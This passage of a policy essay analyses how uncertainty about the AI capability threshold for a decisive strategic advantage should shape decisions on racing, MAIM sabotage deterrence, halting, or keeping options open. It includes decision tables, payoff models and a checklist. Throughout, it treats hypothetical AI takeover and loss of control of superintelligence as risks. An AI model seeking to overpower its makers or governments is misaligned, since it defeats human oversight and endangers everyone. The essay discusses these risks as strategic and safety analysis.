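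The pooled estimate of 17% is the probability that the AI is past the 50% threshold, not the probability that a takeover succeeds. An AI past the threshold would succeed at least half the time, and one below it would succeed less than half the time, and possibly never. If the holder attempts a takeover, the chance of success could therefore be anywhere from just under 9% to nearly 59%.

### When the disagreement doesn't matter

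To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an AI past the threshold would certainly cause a loss of 100, and a weaker one wouldn't. A precaution that prevents the loss pays if

probability × loss > cost

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. People who put the probability at 2%, 20% or 50% should all take it, and they don't need to agree on the capability threshold until they face a choice where their estimates favor different actions.

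This depends on the precaution working. If it worked only half the time, and only half of possible holders would attempt a takeover, the precaution would be worth taking only if the estimated probability were above 4%. Someone who believed the 2% estimate would be right to reject it.

Now suppose that a fully effective precaution costs 10, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 10%. The person at 2% refuses it and the other two accept. Although the two forecasters used the same evidence and weights, the one who averaged the probabilities got 17% and accepts, while the one who averaged the odds got 9% and refuses.

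### Choosing what works tolerably across the range

Robust decision-making is a way to choose when people can't agree on a probability. The decision-maker looks for an option that does tolerably well across the whole range of estimates, rather than the best option at a single estimate such as 17%. One version measures how far each option falls short of the best available option at each probability, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

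Suppose there is also a partial precaution that costs 3 and prevents 80% of the loss. The table gives the total expected cost of each option, including any loss it fails to prevent:

| Option | If the probability is 2% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% | Furthest behind the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Partial precaution | 3.4 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Full precaution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

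The partial precaution is never more than 3 worse than the best option. It has the lowest expected loss at both 17% and 9%, so the decision doesn't depend on which way of averaging is right. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) take a similar approach in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They compare six possible American strategies and finish with several "no-regret steps" to build on.

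The method still requires someone to decide which estimates belong in the range, and a single extreme one can change the answer. It is also limited because some choices have no partial version. A government can buy half as many decoys, but bombing half a data centre could still start a full-scale war.

### The cost of each mistake

A government that overestimates the threshold may leave its networks and nuclear forces as they are because it thinks no AI could threaten them for decades. A developer that makes the same mistake may introduce its safeguards too late.

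Setting the threshold too low is cautious when choosing decoys or safeguards, but reckless when deciding whether to attack. Suppose a rival's AI project would cause a loss of 100 if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, and destroying the project would carry a risk of war equivalent to a loss of 40. Attacking reduces the expected loss only if the probability of the rival gaining that advantage is above 40%. A government that believed the 50% estimate would attack. If the true probability were 2%, it would have accepted an expected loss of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

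Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, has already written about such attacks. His paper, covered in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, considers what the United States might do if China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The options include sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and then missiles and bombs. Stokes calls bombing the final and most dangerous option, so the headline is blunter than the passages it is based on.

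### Why a false belief can be dangerous

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI won't make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so the preventive attack that Patell and Guest worried about could happen even if Fearon is right.

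Mueller and David Frelinger apply this to the AI race in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They warn that it is dangerous for the United States if countries expect whoever comes first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In RAND's podcast about the paper, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" that make countries unpredictable.

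Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems incomplete when applied to beliefs about a DSA. Once AGI arrived, people would know it was possible, but they could still argue for years about whether it can find submarines.

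### Threatening to sabotage a bid

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the system of sabotage threats that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, is a response to these fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning:

1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals.
2. The rivals can't trust it not to, whatever it promises.
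3. They can stop it, because AI data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
4. If everyone knows this, states have a reason to avoid the most threatening kinds of development and to accept inspections.

Sabotage would begin with small interventions and escalate if the rival continued. The main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AIs design the next generation without people.

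This red line is easier to verify than a capability threshold, because spies can look for an activity more easily than they can judge whether an AI is capable enough to gain a DSA. But crossing the line might not bring a project close to a DSA, since fully autonomous research could still be held up by the need for physical experiments. A project might also approach a DSA while people still direct its research, which METR's findings about Anthropic show AI can already speed up. A state would therefore have to decide how much human involvement makes a project acceptable.

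AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't watch each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a rival has crossed the red line, and that spies raise the alarm in 80% of cases where it has and 20% of cases where it hasn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has crossed the line is only 31%. That may justify disrupting a training run, but on the earlier figures it wouldn't justify an attack with a loss of 40.

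Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces a determined state to spend money on protection and steers it towards less alarming methods. This is fair, but a state that would lose everything by waiting might speed up instead.

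David Abecassis, another critic, worries that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the established conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think precision matters less than MIRI suggests. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

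They also argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the temptation, but endorsing MAIM could spread the belief that a DSA is close. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "compelling" but proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

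### The case for racing, and the trap in it

Someone who believes that superintelligence brings a DSA may conclude that their country must build it first. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Katzke and Futerman present the argument most carefully. In their example, the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China builds one and that the result is just as bad for America. A government that cares only about its own survival will build.

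Katzke and Futerman think the race is self-defeating because the belief driving it, that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage, also gives China a strong reason to attack the American project early. The United States could avoid this problem only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it was winning. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. If Chinese spies can steal the AI, the United States loses its lead, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people who control it enormous power over their own country.

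Doubt about the threshold changes this calculation. Suppose there is only a 17% chance that a superintelligence would be past the threshold, and that a weaker one could neither conquer a rival nor overpower its makers. The risks of 10% and 20% then shrink to 1.7% and 3.4%. Building still looks slightly better, but not if it adds a 2% chance of an equally disastrous war. With the original figures, the added chance of war would have to exceed 10% to change the decision. But rivals with the same doubts would be less likely to attack, so the trap is most dangerous for countries that are sure a DSA is within reach.

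Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if q is above 1/9, or only about 11%.

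That conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself, and if it were above 10, the country would race even against a rival it trusted completely. The figure is largely a guess about the DSA threshold and whether the winner could control its AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

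Kluth compares the contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. This comparison is less hopeful, because each driver gains by convincing the other that he won't swerve.

### Race, deter, halt or keep options open

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that nobody knows how to control AI that is vastly smarter than people, and that only an international ban can prevent disaster. This argument doesn't require any state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it does assume that an AI acting for itself could overpower governments. That is also a claim about the capability threshold, with the AI rather than a state holding the advantage.

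| Policy | When it makes sense | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The leader can gain a DSA, control its AI and avoid a preventive attack | The leader runs all the risks and gains no decisive advantage |
| Deter | States can spot dangerous projects in time and stop them without a war | They attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one |
| Halt | Governments can verify that everyone has stopped | Someone cheats, or the world gives up the benefits of AI that was never that dangerous |
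| Keep options open | Clear warning comes while the options still exist | A government spends heavily and still decides too late |

In September 2026, RAND researchers argued for keeping options open, a strategy they called Freedom of Action. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in detail in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). He lists seven possible strategies from the RAND paper, ranging from American dominance to a global moratorium. The most pessimistic is to build hardened settlements where some people could survive. The Deterrence strategy differs from MAIM because the United States would stop its own most advanced development and prevent everyone else's, by force if necessary.

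The choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to restrain themselves, whether one of them could gain a DSA, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. Even a perfect estimate of the DSA threshold would resolve only one of these. Racing would still be a mistake if a DSA were easy to gain but nobody could live safely alongside the AI that provided it.

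RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026) says that each of the strategies relies on unresolved assumptions, and that committing too early or too late closes off options. The United States should therefore fund work that several strategies would need. According to Clark, this includes AI safety research, better knowledge of AI and computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Verification, for example, is useful under several strategies because it would make a halt enforceable, make deterrence less prone to false alarms, and help a country in a race judge how far ahead it is.

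However, some preparations close off other options. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient so that attacking it is less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since their plan needs the projects to stay vulnerable. A government can't fully follow both recommendations. Waiting is also risky if a lead is brief. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that AI-driven discoveries will spread quickly to America's rivals, leaving little time to turn them into an advantage.

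Anyone who keeps their options open should say in advance what would make them choose, because otherwise they can always find a reason to wait for another result. For example, a government might commit to seeking a halt if an AI passed a particular test against active defenders.

### Whether the uncertainty will last

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, thinks the uncertainty about who would win is "robust and durable". In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. He expects this uncertainty to eventually push governments towards cooperation. He recommends that they prepare detailed plans for a late pivot, but doesn't ask them to change course today. In that pivot, AI would help them design and quickly build defences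 on a huge scale, together with ways to verify that nobody was preparing an attack.

Drexler is probably right that the outcome of a war will remain uncertain, because nobody can rehearse one. Other parts of the uncertainty may shrink as researchers test AI against active defenders. His expectation that doubt will make governments cautious is less convincing. A government that feared waiting could act early despite poor odds, like the competing AIs Sotala describes. Drexler himself notes that if one power became confident of winning, an adversary might strike first.

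Others doubt that such a threshold exists. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes AI as a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". It argues that a country gains more by putting AI to use quickly than by training the best model, and that the American military can take over a year to certify a model. A commentary in Lawfare similarly argues that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line.

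These are good reasons to reject a fixed capability level that would be enough against any rival, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also do. They don't rule out a threshold for a particular holder and particular rivals, since capability can increase gradually and still cross a threshold. But for some holders no AI may be capable enough, so a forecaster should assign a probability to that possibility as well as estimating where the threshold would be if there is one.

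### A checklist for published claims

The questions below apply to any published claim. The answers are for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a state with sole access to superintelligence would probably be able to dominate its rivals completely. A claim may be true even if an answer is missing, but nobody can pool it with other estimates until someone supplies that answer.

| Question | Answer for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim |
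|---|---|
| Who would hold the advantage, and with what other resources? | A state, which could be a superpower or a much weaker country |
| What AI and defences would the rivals have? | No superintelligence, so the claim doesn't cover a rival that catches up after a few months |
| How long would the holder have? | Long enough to develop new weapons "quickly", with no period given |
| What counts as success, and how probable is it? | Complete domination, which is "likely", with no percentage |
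| Which step is the most doubtful? | Overcoming nuclear deterrence, which they say "might" happen |
| What is the evidence, and do its parts share an assumption? | The expected research ability of superhuman AI, and AI companies' plans to automate research; both assume that automated research pays off |
| What result would lower the estimate? | They name none; one candidate is AI that does most research without speeding up weapons development |
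| What would the author like people to do, and which mistake would make that harmful? | Threaten sabotage, which could start a needless conflict if the true threshold is much higher |
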